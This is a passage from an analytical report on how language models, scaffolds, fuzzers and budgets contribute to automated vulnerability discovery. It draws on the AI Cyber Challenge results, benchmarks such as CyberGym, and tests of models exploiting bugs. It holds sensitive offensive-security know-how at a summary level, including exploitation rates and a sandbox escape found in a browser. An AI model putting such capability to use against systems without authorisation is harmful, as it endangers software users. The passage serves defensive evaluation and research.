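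The unsolved Java bugs show a weakness in fuzzing that better models alone might not fix. One fuzz target for PDFBox could reach six planted bugs, four that made the program hang and two that made it run out of memory. Once a fuzzer triggered an easy hang, it kept hitting the same one and never reached the deeper bugs. Hangs also produce nearly identical reports, so the systems tended to discard new hangs as duplicates. A system could have temporarily patched the first hang and continued fuzzing, but none tried this.

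The fuzzer apparently also found two bugs that no team found. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs. If fuzzing alone missed 22 of those 54, the teams found only 32 of the 34 it found.

Individual teams missed many more of the easy bugs, mostly for mundane reasons. PDFBox came with its own copy of Jazzer, which replaced the modified version that some systems relied on. One bug in systemd crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once threw away valid proofs. Other systems used the wrong sanitizer. A model that understood vulnerabilities better would not directly fix these problems. A good coding agent might have noticed and repaired them, but Zhang and colleagues point out that no team tried using one for this.

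### Did the models make the difference?

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the teams' advantage over fuzzing to language models. Nearly every team added models to its bug-finding, while only a few improved the fuzzers. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain are the best examples, because their bug-finding was mostly ordinary parallel fuzzing plus models. All three solved several bugs that fuzzing alone had missed.

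This argument is plausible, but it relies on a list of what each system contained. Nobody reran the systems with the models switched off, and the analysis by Zhang and colleagues lists the lack of such an experiment as a limitation. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on that analysis, note in *OSS-CRS* that the contest "provided no way to attribute results to individual techniques". The analysis also isn't independent, since its authors include members of three of the competing teams and some of the organisers.

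BugBuster is the hardest case for the argument. It used models very little, yet it too solved at least seven bugs that fuzzing alone had missed. There are at least three possible explanations:

- A small number of model-written seeds may be enough to get a fuzzer past the difficult formats. The models would then deserve much of the credit even though they cost little.
- BugBuster's better fuzzing may have found the bugs. It used AFL++ as well as the default fuzzers, had lists of useful keywords and collected seeds before the contest.
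- BugBuster spent $38,700 on computing, so it could fuzz for far longer than Zhang and colleagues did.

Rerunning BugBuster without its model-written seeds would help separate these explanations. Without that experiment, we can't tell from its results how much the models contributed.

Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain differed from the fuzzing baseline in ways besides their use of models. Each had tools for searching code, and RoboDuck had seeds that Theori had downloaded in advance. Four of the seven teams also gave their agents descriptions of common types of weakness. At most, the comparison measures the combined contribution of the models and the scaffolds that make them useful.

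More computing is unlikely to explain most of the 14 Java bugs that the teams found beyond the baseline. In Team Atlanta's later experiment with Gondar, which drew partly on bugs from this contest, extra processor time didn't help Jazzer trigger more vulnerabilities, but model-based agents did. There is no comparable experiment for the eight C bugs, and fuzzers work best on C.

DARPA also reports that teams found 86% of the planted bugs in the final, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. Models improved a great deal during that year, but the finalists also spent it improving the rest of their systems, and the semifinal had different challenges and a more restricted environment.

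### Why one team credits fuzzing and another credits models

The teams' own figures seem to contradict each other. Kim and colleagues traced 118 successful proofs in Atlantis's logs to the part of the system that produced them:

| Source of the proof | Share |
|---|---|
| The fuzzer that came with the project | 49.2% |
| Seed files that came with the project | 7.6% |
| Model-written grammars | 6.8% |
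| The group of agents | 5.9% |
| Fuzzing combined with a constraint solver | 1.7% |
| Separate components for C and Java, which mix fuzzing and models | 28.0% |
| Unknown | 0.8% |

By contrast, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* states that FuzzingBrain generates about 90% of its proofs of vulnerability "through direct AI reasoning". Trail of Bits was a competitor and wrote this before DARPA announced the results. It had not seen the other teams' code, and it calls its account of them a "best guess" based on podcast interviews.

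Sheng and colleagues, who developed FuzzingBrain, similarly report that models found nearly all the proofs in the contest's three unscored practice rounds and that libFuzzer contributed only one or two. They can't check the final in the same way because most of their logs disappeared when the cloud machines shut down.

Even if both accounts are accurate, they don't show that Atlantis needed fuzzing or that FuzzingBrain needed models. Either method could have found many of the bugs, and whichever found a bug first got the credit. Atlantis ran fuzzers on a huge number of processors. FuzzingBrain's only fuzzer was libFuzzer, which it stopped after half the available time at the latest, and often sooner if the system had already found a proof. Its models usually succeeded within the first 30 minutes, which left the fuzzer little chance to get the credit.

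The Atlantis figures also don't show how its components helped each other. Kim and colleagues saw inputs from one component reach new code, where another component, including the ordinary fuzzer, later found a bug. If a model writes a valid archive and the fuzzer changes one byte to make the program crash, the fuzzer gets all the credit.

Counting proofs also gives too much weight to bugs that are easy to trigger in several ways. Libexif, an image-metadata library, had only two planted bugs but accounted for 25 of Atlantis's 118 proofs. Counting fuzz targets instead partly avoids this problem. Atlantis's logs record successful proofs in 48 identifiable fuzz targets. The project's own fuzzer was the only component that succeeded in 23 of them, while only the model-written grammars or the group of agents succeeded in four.

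Those four bugs are the clearest evidence in the logs that the models added something, because no other part of Atlantis found them. But they don't show how many bugs Atlantis would have missed without the models. The fuzzer might have found some of the four later, and it might have missed other bugs that it found with the help of model-written seeds.

### What the final ranking measured

It would be a mistake to rank the five approaches by the teams' final scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the gap between teams came from how well their systems kept running:

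| System | Final score | Points for C proofs | Points for Java proofs | Spending on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 52.6 | 27.0 | $29,400 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 31.0 | 21.3 | $21,100 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 22.7 | 31.6 | $11,500 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 22.6 | 29.7 | $12,200 |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 31.4 | 16.5 | $2,900 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 49.1 | 21.1 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | $600 |

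Buttercup stopped making progress after the third of the final's seven phases, and RoboDuck after the fourth. The likely cause was a Wireshark challenge with 47 fuzz targets, each about 21 gigabytes once compiled. Together they needed about a terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system that didn't manage its disks carefully. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory, and FuzzingBrain submitted nothing after the fourth day.

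Atlantis also had problems, failing without warning on every challenge from POI, a Java library for Office documents, which contained seven planted bugs. But it scored in all seven phases and built most of its lead after the second. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

Mistakes in submitting results also affected the ranking. RoboDuck would have beaten Buttercup without its penalty for inaccurate submissions. BugBuster lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission code, which is why it came sixth despite finding so many vulnerabilities.

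Trail of Bits (2025) calls language models "money well-spent" and notes that the top two teams spent the most on them. Ranking all seven teams by model spending gives the same order as ranking them by final score, except that RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain are swapped. The rank correlation is 0.96, where 1 means identical order.

But most of the final score comes from points for patches and grouping, and every team used models to write patches. For proofs alone, the rank correlation with model spending falls to 0.54, which could easily arise by chance with only seven teams. BugBuster came second on proofs, ahead of Buttercup, which spent 19 times as much on models. Crashes may also explain part of the correlation with the final score, because a system that has stopped running neither spends money nor scores points.

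The scores for C and Java proofs are more informative. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, the two systems that relied most on models, came first and second in Java even though both stopped early. Atlantis and BugBuster, which both invested heavily in fuzzing, led in C. This split fits the baseline, in which plain fuzzing solved 75% of the planted bugs in C but only 17% in Java. System failures explain some of the pattern, because many of the easy C bugs came in later phases, when RoboDuck had already stalled, and Atlantis would probably have scored higher in Java if it hadn't failed on POI. But they can't explain why two systems that stopped early still did best in Java.

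### Bugs that nobody had planted

The systems also found vulnerabilities that the organisers didn't know about. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects, and report that every team found at least one. They don't explain the difference, but it's probably because the organisers had more time to sort through the submissions.

Confusion between planted and unplanted bugs has also made some published totals misleading. DARPA first gave the number of planted bugs as 70, then corrected it to 63. Kim and colleagues still use the old number and credit Atlantis with "43/70", or 61%. But the team totals in their table seem to include unplanted bugs, since they list 28 for FuzzingBrain, and Sheng and colleagues say that six of those were previously unknown. So dividing Atlantis's 43 by 63 wouldn't give the share of planted bugs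 it found either.

The 25 unplanted bugs are better evidence about real software than the planted ones, since nobody designed them to suit a particular method. Gondar, a component of Atlantis, found three of them. But the fuzzing baseline doesn't show how many of the 25 needed a model, because Zhang and colleagues measured it only on planted bugs and stopped each run once it had found them all. Most of the projects had been in OSS-Fuzz before the contest, so some fuzzing had already missed their bugs. The organisers had specially added others, where even a plain fuzzer might have found new bugs.

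## Changing only the scaffold, then changing only the model

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge differed in their models, scaffolds, fuzzers and budgets, so we can't tell from the results which difference mattered most. Other researchers have tried to change only one of these, some by putting the same model into several scaffolds and others by putting several models into the same scaffold.

An early example was Naptime, a 2024 scaffold from Google's Project Zero. Models using it scored much higher on CyberSecEval 2 than they had under the benchmark's original setup, which allowed only a single reply. But Glazunov and Brand changed the tools, the prompt and the number of attempts together, so the result doesn't show which changes helped.

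### A very small model and nine planted bugs

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme effect of a scaffold in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine different types of vulnerability in it, including two kinds of buffer overflow, a use of freed memory, a command injection and a password written into the code. The program also uses some dangerous functions correctly, to mislead tools that only search for suspicious function names.

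The model, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, has 1.2 billion parameters and runs on an ordinary laptop. The full pipeline around it works in two stages:

1. Up to seven agents, each with its own role, examine the source code. Handwritten search patterns pick out suspicious lines, the model cites lines that it considers vulnerable, and a table converts the matches into standard vulnerability types.
2. A fuzzer runs the program under AddressSanitizer. It starts from inputs that the researchers wrote by hand, and the model suggests variations on them.

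This pipeline found all nine vulnerabilities in about four minutes. Riegler and colleagues then switched off the handwritten inputs, the search patterns and the conversion table, but kept AddressSanitizer. A vulnerability now counted only if the model pointed to the right line or wrote an input that made the program crash. The model pointed to two of the nine, named the correct type for one of them, and triggered none. Its inputs contained placeholder text, cut-off commands and the names of constants where their values should have been.

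In the full pipeline, the fuzzing stage, which relied mainly on the handwritten inputs, found seven of the nine bugs. A search for a certain kind of multiplication found an integer overflow, and another search found the password, the only bug also credited to the model's own reading. The pipeline might therefore have found all nine without the model, but both setups that Riegler and colleagues compared included it.

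The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a good scaffold can turn a poor model into a good bug finder. It's much better evidence for Riegler and colleagues' narrower point that an evaluator who sees only "9 of 9" may credit the model with work that conventional tools did.

Riegler and colleagues also developed the pipeline over five versions against the same nine bugs. It found the last one, the integer overflow, after they added a search pattern for that kind of mistake. An earlier version had scored 100% by reading the names of the vulnerability types from comments in the code. They accept that the score of nine is largely due to this tuning, but argue that the gap between the two setups isn't, because improving the scaffold can't help a model that runs without it.

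This is right about the zero but not about the size of the gap. The upper end is the nine bugs the pipeline found, and a pipeline built for other bugs would probably have found fewer of them. The lower end is also uncertain, because the model reading the code pointed to between zero and four of the planted bugs in different runs of the same setup.

The model is also far weaker than anything people normally use for this work. GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest model in Fort's first test, uses three times as many parameters per token. When a model can't write a usable input, the scaffold has to do everything, so the result may not apply to models that can.

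### Sonnet 4.5 in two scaffolds

Shi and colleagues ran a more realistic comparison on their benchmark, CyberGym-E2E. Each task gives an agent a fuzz target and a real open-source project containing a vulnerability that OSS-Fuzz once found. The typical project has about 600,000 lines of code. The agent can compile and run the program, and it has to find a vulnerability, write an input that triggers a sanitizer, and then write a patch. In the main comparison, every agent had 90 minutes and $10 for each of 615 tasks.

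Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the tasks in Claude Code and in OpenHands, an agent program that works with many models:

| Share of tasks in which Sonnet 4.5 succeeded | Claude Code | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an input that crashed the program | 18.1% | 9.3% |
| Also wrote a patch that worked and passed the project's tests | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Wrote a working patch when given the crashing input | 77.4% | 68.9% |

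The same model found almost twice as many crashes when run in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Shi and colleagues think the main reason is how each scaffold reads code. OpenHands often loads a whole source file into the model's context (the text it can consider at once), even when only a few lines matter. Claude Code searches for particular words and reads only the code around them. It also keeps a to-do list, which helps the model avoid rereading files. OpenHands therefore fills the context sooner, and the model can't explore as far before it runs out of room or money.

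This explanation fits the last row of the table. When the agent already has a crashing input and the sanitizer's report, it has little left to search for, and Claude Code's advantage shrinks from a factor of two to about 12%.

The explanation also means that the spending limit accounts for some of the difference. Both scaffolds had $10 per task, but OpenHands spent more of it on text the model didn't need. A higher limit might have narrowed the gap, although it wouldn't have made the context larger. In Claude Code, raising the limit from $5 to $10 barely helped Sonnet 4.5, which completed 10.4% of tasks from crash to patch at the lower limit and 10.6% at the higher one.

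Another change to the scaffold did help. Shi and colleagues gave the agent a second attempt at the tasks it had failed, with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it hadn't worked. Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose from 10.6% to 15.4%, and Opus 4.5's, with no spending limit, rose from 34.1% to 41.2%. Shi and colleagues say that simply trying again wouldn't have achieved this, because agents without feedback tend to repeat their mistakes.

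### AgentFlow's fourfold spread

AgentFlow, a 2026 system by Liu, Shou and colleagues, searches for better scaffolds automatically. It represents a scaffold as a small program that describes the agents and how they work together. After each trial, an optimiser proposes changes based on code coverage, sanitizer reports and a record of what the agents did.

According to Riegler and colleagues' summary of the results, publicly ranked scaffolds that all used the same model passed between about 20% and 80% of a set of 89 tasks. This is the widest range reported for a capable model. But the tasks come from *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, 2026), a benchmark of general command-line work, and don't measure how well an agent finds vulnerabilities.

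The range is also much narrower among the better scaffolds. Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, ranks AgentFlow first with 84.3%. The tenth scaffold scored 65.6%, and all ten ran on a Claude Opus 4 model. Replacing a poor scaffold with the best one might therefore quadruple a model's score, but replacing an already competitive scaffold would raise it by less than 30%.

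AgentFlow also found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used web browser when Liu and colleagues ran it with an open-weight model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token. The browser's developer confirmed all ten. Two were critical because they let an attacker escape the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer.

That is impressive for a model anyone can download, and it is stronger evidence for scaffolds than the nine planted bugs. But the search used 192 graphics processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. Measuring how much the optimised scaffold contributed would require running the same model in an ordinary scaffold for the same number of processor-hours.

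### Four models in eight setups

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) varied both the model and the scaffold in a search for vulnerabilities in a real program that passes requests on to language models. The program's source code is public, but its vulnerabilities weren't yet public when the tests took place, so no model could have learned about them in training.

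Their scaffold first uses simple patterns to choose about 150 files, then has an agent read them and report vulnerabilities. The same model checks its own reports and discards any it no longer judges correct. A model from a different family then reviews the remaining reports, and the next step is an attempt to confirm the bug with a working attack. The agent that looks for bugs isn't allowed to run the code.

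Galea Curmi and Wilde kept these stages the same and changed only what the agent received at the start. The simplest setup was a short request to review the code for vulnerabilities. A second used a much longer prompt that included a table of 27 vulnerability categories and advice on avoiding false alarms. Six more setups added information about the program to the long prompt. The main one added a CodeQL-generated map showing which functions call each other and where an attacker's data enters the program.

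These are the average numbers of confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs:

| Setup | Gemma 4 31B | GLM-5.1 | Composer 2.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 13 | 30.5 | 72.5 | 80 |
| Long prompt | 21 | 71.5 | 91.5 | 86.5 |
| Long prompt and CodeQL map | 25.5 | 42 | 87 | 80 |
| Best of all eight setups | 25.5 | 71.5 | 91.5 | 91 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise the difference between the first and third rows. When they weighted vulnerabilities by severity, the improvement was 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5. They conclude that extra context helps weaker models most, perhaps because a strong model can work out on its own which functions call which.

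The conclusion is plausible, but the steady decline depends on which rows are compared. GLM-5.1 gained far more from the long prompt alone than Gemma did, but lost most of that gain when the CodeQL map was included. Composer and GPT-5.5 also found fewer vulnerabilities with the map than without it, and only Gemma found more.

The long prompt may have helped GLM-5.1 mainly by making it work longer, which could explain part of this odd pattern. Its runs cost $70.80 each with the long prompt, compared with $13.30 with the short prompt and $24.10 with the map. The long-prompt runs may instead have differed in some other way. GPT-5.5's runs cost about the same in every setup, and its results changed little.

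These numbers are also very noisy. With the short prompt, a model's count could change by a third from one run to the next. Taking the best of eight setups favours lucky runs, so the last row probably overstates what a well-chosen scaffold adds.

Even so, Gemma found the fewest vulnerabilities in every row and GLM-5.1 the second fewest. Gemma found fewer in its best setup than GLM-5.1 did in its worst, but GLM-5.1 found more in its best setup (71.5) than Composer did in its worst (67). Better context narrowed the gap between the weakest and strongest models from a factor of six to about three and a half, but it didn't change the models' order much.

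A scaffold can also improve a model's results without helping it find more bugs. With the CodeQL map, GPT-5.5 found no more vulnerabilities than with the short prompt, but the share of its reports that were false or impossible to confirm fell from 10% to 5.3%. The same map raised that share from 13.3% to 29.4% for GLM-5.1.

### Several Claude models on the same fuzz targets

Anthropic's internal tests vary the model instead of the scaffold. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, which have roughly 7,000 entry points in total. Each model gets one run on each entry point, and the researchers grade the worst crash it produces from 1, for a basic crash, to 5, for complete control over what the program does next.

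| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | 150 to 175 | about 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 in tiers 1 and 2 together | | a handful in tiers 3 and 4 together | | 10 |

If the tiers don't overlap, the two older models each crashed 250 to 275 targets, and Mythos Preview crashed a little more than twice as many. The difference is much larger for severe crashes. Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs with all their known bugs fixed, and neither older model got past tier 3.

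This effect is specific to the models compared, not a general effect of using a better model. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had almost the same results, so replacing one with the other would have suggested that the choice of weights hardly matters.

The comparison also gives each model the same number of attempts but not the same budget, so more is spent on a model that uses more tokens per run or costs more per token. Anthropic chose, ran and graded the test itself. It presumably used the same scaffold for each model, since a regular internal test is meant to compare models.

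Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on CyberGym, an earlier benchmark from Shi's group at Berkeley. Each of CyberGym's roughly 1,500 tasks gives the agent a project and a description of a known vulnerability. The agent has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one.

The gap looks small next to the OSS-Fuzz results for two reasons. First, a model that already solves two thirds of the tasks can't double its score. The failure rate is more informative, and it fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Second, the task leaves out much of the searching, because CyberGym's descriptions can name the vulnerable function, as Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEC-bench Pro*.

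The choice of model matters much more for exploiting bugs than for finding them, at least in Anthropic's tests. Opus 4.6 had found a number of vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but it turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

### Fifteen models in one simple agent

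Galea Curmi and Wilde tested a much wider range of models. They ran 15 of them in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a model type commands and read the output. All 15 had the long prompt and examined the same code.

GLM-5.3 did best, with an average of 121 confirmed vulnerabilities per run, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 11.5. This tenfold difference is mostly due to the two weakest models, because the other 13 found between 46.5 and 121. GLM-5.3 found 70% more than GLM-5.1, an older version of the same model.

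Price was a poor predictor of how many vulnerabilities a model found. The small GLM-5.3-Flash, running in another simple agent, OpenCode, found 93.5 vulnerabilities at about five cents each. Opus 5, running in Claude Code, found 76.5 at $1.34 each. This fits Fort's view that cheap models can be very good at detection, but it doesn't support the claim that any adequate model will do, because some cheap models were several times better than others.

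Changing the model also changed which bugs were found. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and agent program twice each and confirmed 265 distinct vulnerabilities. The best combination, which used GLM-5.3, found 60% of them. About one in seven were found by only one model. A company might therefore find more vulnerabilities by running two middling models than by running the best one twice.

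These agents could only read code, and most of the vulnerabilities were flaws typical of web services, such as requests that get around a security rule. Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran a small extra test on memory errors in C and C++, using 21 CyberGym tasks. They gave each model the file that contained the bug but no description of it. With the long prompt, Gemma found 4, GLM-5.1 found 8, GPT-5.5 found 14 and Composer found 17. Adding the CodeQL map raised each model's result by one or two. The gap between Gemma and Composer is too large to be luck, but a gain of one or two on so few tasks could easily be.

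Testing on known bugs raises another doubt, because a newer model may have read about more of them during training. Shi and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on bugs disclosed before and after each model's training data ends. Opus 4.5, with no spending limit, completed 34.2% of the older tasks and 34.8% of the newer ones. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 21.7% of the older tasks and 13.0% of the newer ones. That difference could be due to chance, but some help from memory can't be ruled out.

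### How budget changes the ranking

A comparison that fixes the scaffold and changes the model still has to decide how much each model may spend. Shi and colleagues show how much can depend on this. They ran Opus 4.5 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code and worked out how many tasks each had completed, from finding a bug to patching it, at different spending limits:

| Limit per task | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
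|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| $2 | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| $5 | 11.0% | 10.4% |
| $10 | 19.2% | 10.6% |
| None | 34.1% | not tested |

At $1 or $2, Sonnet 4.5 looks better than Opus 4.5 at finding bugs. The two are about equal at $5, and Opus 4.5 completes almost twice as many tasks at $10. Each model's weights and scaffold stayed the same across these rows.

The newer Opus 4.6 shows the same effect. It crashed the program in 39.7% of the enlarged benchmark's 920 tasks with a limit of $10 per task, and in 66.3% without the limit. Removing the limit raised the score more than moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 under the $10 limit, which raised it from 24.9% to 39.7%, although Opus 4.5 was tested on only the original 615 tasks.

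Under the limit, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex agent scored 67.9%, far ahead of Opus 4.6. Removing the limit for Opus 4.6 but not for GPT-5.4 brought Opus 4.6 within two points.

The extra money went almost entirely towards finding bugs. When Opus 4.6 received a crashing input and only had to write the patch, removing the limit raised its success rate only from 84.1% to 85.8%. This is consistent with most of the cost coming from searching a large codebase.

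However, a bigger budget can't simply replace a better model. Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing between $5 and $10, while Opus 4.5 gained eight percentage points and kept improving above $10. Extra money apparently helps a stronger model more than a weaker one, and the same is probably true of extra time. Lee and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 in Claude Code often ran out of time on difficult bugs in browsers and the Linux kernel, but solved most of the tasks it finished.

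### Which change makes the biggest difference?

The table below lists some of these results. The ratios aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and definitions of success differ.

| What changed | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scaffold** | | | |
| LFM2.5 without and with handmade parts (Riegler and colleagues) | 2 cited, 0 triggered | 9 found | 4.5 or more |
| Sonnet 4.5 from OpenHands to Claude Code (Shi and colleagues) | 9.3% | 18.1% | 1.9 |
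| GLM-5.1 from the short to the long prompt (Galea Curmi and Wilde) | 30.5 | 71.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 from the short prompt to its best setup (Galea Curmi and Wilde) | 80 | 91 | 1.1 |
| **Model** | | | |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, $10 limit (Shi and colleagues) | 18.1% | 24.9% | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview on OSS-Fuzz projects (Carlini and colleagues) | 250 to 275 | about 600 | 2.2 to 2.4 |
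| Gemma to GPT-5.5 with the short prompt (Galea Curmi and Wilde) | 13 | 80 | 6.2 |
| **Budget** | | | |
| Opus 4.6 with and without the $10 limit (Shi and colleagues) | 39.7% | 66.3% | 1.7 |

The size of each effect depends mostly on how different the compared models or scaffolds are. Weights look decisive when a tiny model is compared with a leading one, as do scaffolds when a bad one is compared with an excellent one. Switching between two good scaffolds has about as much effect as switching between last year's leading model and this year's. Either change roughly doubles the number of bugs found at most.

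The larger gaps between models are harder to close by changing the scaffold. Gemma found about a sixth as many vulnerabilities as GPT-5.5, and none of the eight setups brought it close. Only one scaffold in the table had an effect that large, and its developers had tuned it on the bugs in the test. This pattern may not always hold, because AgentFlow's browser bugs show that an open-weight model can do very demanding work with a carefully optimised scaffold and a lot of computing power.

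The ideal experiment would test weak and strong models, each with few tools and with many, on the same bugs and with the same budget. It would show how far one component can make up for another, though it wouldn't divide the credit uniquely, for the reasons shown in the Shapley examples. Results for two of the four combinations are still mostly missing.

One missing test is of a strong model with its tools removed. GPT-5.5 couldn't run the program and did almost as well with the short prompt as with any other, but it could still search the files, and other parts of the system checked its reports. Mythos Preview could run and debug the programs it examined, and nobody has published its results on the same fuzz targets without a debugger, a sanitizer or the ability to execute code.

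*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) comes closer, using commercial software whose source code isn't available, including parts of Windows. General coding agents found flaws almost as well as specialised ones, but had trouble proving them with a debugger. When the researchers gave them extra tools for exploring and debugging the programs, they became competitive at proving flaws too. This suggests that a strong model without good tools can still suspect the right code but often can't prove that it's flawed.

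The other missing combination is a weak model in the best available scaffold. Lee and colleagues tested six models on 344 known vulnerabilities in two JavaScript engines and the Linux kernel. GPT-5.5 solved 58% of them, while the open-weight GLM-5 solved about 4%. But GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and GLM-5 ran in OpenCode, so the scaffold may explain part of the gap. Running GLM-5 in Codex, or in a scaffold that AgentFlow had optimised for it, would show how much.

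## How much of finding a bug is confirming it

The comparisons so far use different definitions of finding a bug. In Fort's first test, a model was credited with finding the FreeBSD bug if its answer described the overflow. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a system had to submit an input that triggered the bug. A model can correctly suspect a bug from the source code alone, but if only a confirmed crash counts, it also needs an oracle such as a sanitizer, which then gets much of the credit.

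A correct suspicion can be useful without proof. Shadowsocks, one of the programs in the Challenge, had five planted overflows that repeated the same mistake in one large function. Zhang and colleagues report that three systems fixed some of these overflows without triggering them, because a patch for the whole pattern fixed every copy. But models also have many incorrect suspicions, and it is hard to tell them from the correct ones by the text alone.

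### 306 suspicions and nine bugs

Suppose 10 of a project's 1,000 functions contain a vulnerability, and a model flags 90% of the vulnerable functions and 30% of the sound ones. It flags 9 vulnerable functions and 297 sound ones (30% of 990). Only 9 of its 306 reports, or about 3%, are correct, because sound functions far outnumber vulnerable ones.

Now suppose a report counts only if an agent can write an input that makes the program crash under a sanitizer. The agent manages this for two thirds of the real bugs. It also gets a misleading crash for 1% of the false alarms, for example because the fuzz target itself contains a mistake, as in Google's Snappy example. Both rates are invented, but they show the effect:

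| | Flawed functions | Sound functions | Share that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Flagged by the model | 9 | 297 | 3% |
| Confirmed by a crash | 6 | 3 | 67% |

The oracle turned a list of almost all false alarms into one that is mostly right, though it also dropped three real bugs that the model had spotted but couldn't trigger. To produce an equally accurate list without an oracle, while still flagging nine real bugs, the model would have to flag fewer than 0.5% of the functions without bugs, instead of 30%.

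Having an agent confirm reports also spares people the work of weeding out false alarms. If a person needs half an hour to check each report, 306 reports take 153 hours. If an agent can check each one for 50 cents, about what Theori paid to examine a candidate closely, checking all 306 costs $153. It then makes sense to use a model that raises many false alarms, as long as it misses few bugs.

Without this filter, the project's maintainers do the checking. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025, about 20% of submissions to curl's bug bounty programme, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities, were worthless AI-generated text, and only around 5% were valid. In January 2026, Stenberg announced the end of the programme. AISLE also found many real vulnerabilities in curl, but people and automatic checks screened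 the models' findings before they reached the maintainers.

### The same answer for flawed and repaired code

Real models can be even less reliable than the one in this example. After Fort published his first test, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran several models on both versions, three times each:

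| Model | Flagged the flawed version | Cleared the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

All six models flagged the flawed function every time, but only one also cleared the repaired version every time. Fort thinks the prompt, which asked about vulnerabilities, probably encouraged the models to report one. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called both versions vulnerable in every run, so their verdicts didn't distinguish the flawed code from the repaired code. Still, these three models did more than guess luckily, because they correctly described the real overflow in the flawed code.

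The models wrongly flagged the repaired function in 12 of 18 runs. They wouldn't necessarily flag two thirds of all sound code, because a function that handles network data and has just had a missing check added looks much more suspicious than most. But GPT-OSS-120b doesn't reliably recognize sound code, since it was one of the models that wrongly reported a flaw in Fort's Java program.

The most common mistake was arguing that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length. FreeBSD stores this length as an unsigned number, which can't be negative. A scaffold could correct this by letting the model look up the definition, or by making it try the attack, which would fail because no input would overflow the buffer. Fort takes the false alarms as evidence that the system around the model is essential. They also weaken his original result, because part of the apparent skill at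 detection was a readiness to call code vulnerable.

### Where sanitizers stop

Each sanitizer detects only certain errors, so using the wrong one can miss a bug. One of the Challenge's planted bugs, in the video decoder dav1d, was a signed integer overflow. A signed 32-bit number can go up to 2,147,483,647. If a C program adds one more, the language doesn't define the result, and in practice the number often wraps around to a large negative value. If the calculation doesn't lead to an invalid memory access, AddressSanitizer reports nothing. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks for such overflows.

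Several teams had included UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, but Zhang and colleagues found that only Trail of Bits handled the dav1d bug correctly. The difficulty was in checking the input that triggers the bug with the right sanitizer, since ordinary fuzzing produced that input in Zhang and colleagues' own experiment.

Many serious flaws cause no error of this kind. If a website shows one customer another customer's invoices, the program runs normally and returns a well-formed page. Injection flaws, in which a program treats an attacker's text as a command or a database query, don't usually damage memory either. Jazzer can detect some of them, but only because its developers wrote a rule for each. A general rule for access control is much harder to write, because who may see an invoice depends on what the program is for.

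A crash can show that a bug exists, but code that hasn't crashed may still be unsafe. This mattered in another part of the Challenge, where the organisers sent the teams 13 reports from code-analysis tools, eight of them valid, and asked for a verdict on each. Buttercup accepted a report only if it matched a crash the system had already produced. It gave a verdict on only one report, and that verdict was correct. BugBuster and Artiphishell relied mainly on a model's judgement and got 10 and 9 of the 13 right, compared with the 8 they would have got by answering "valid" every time.

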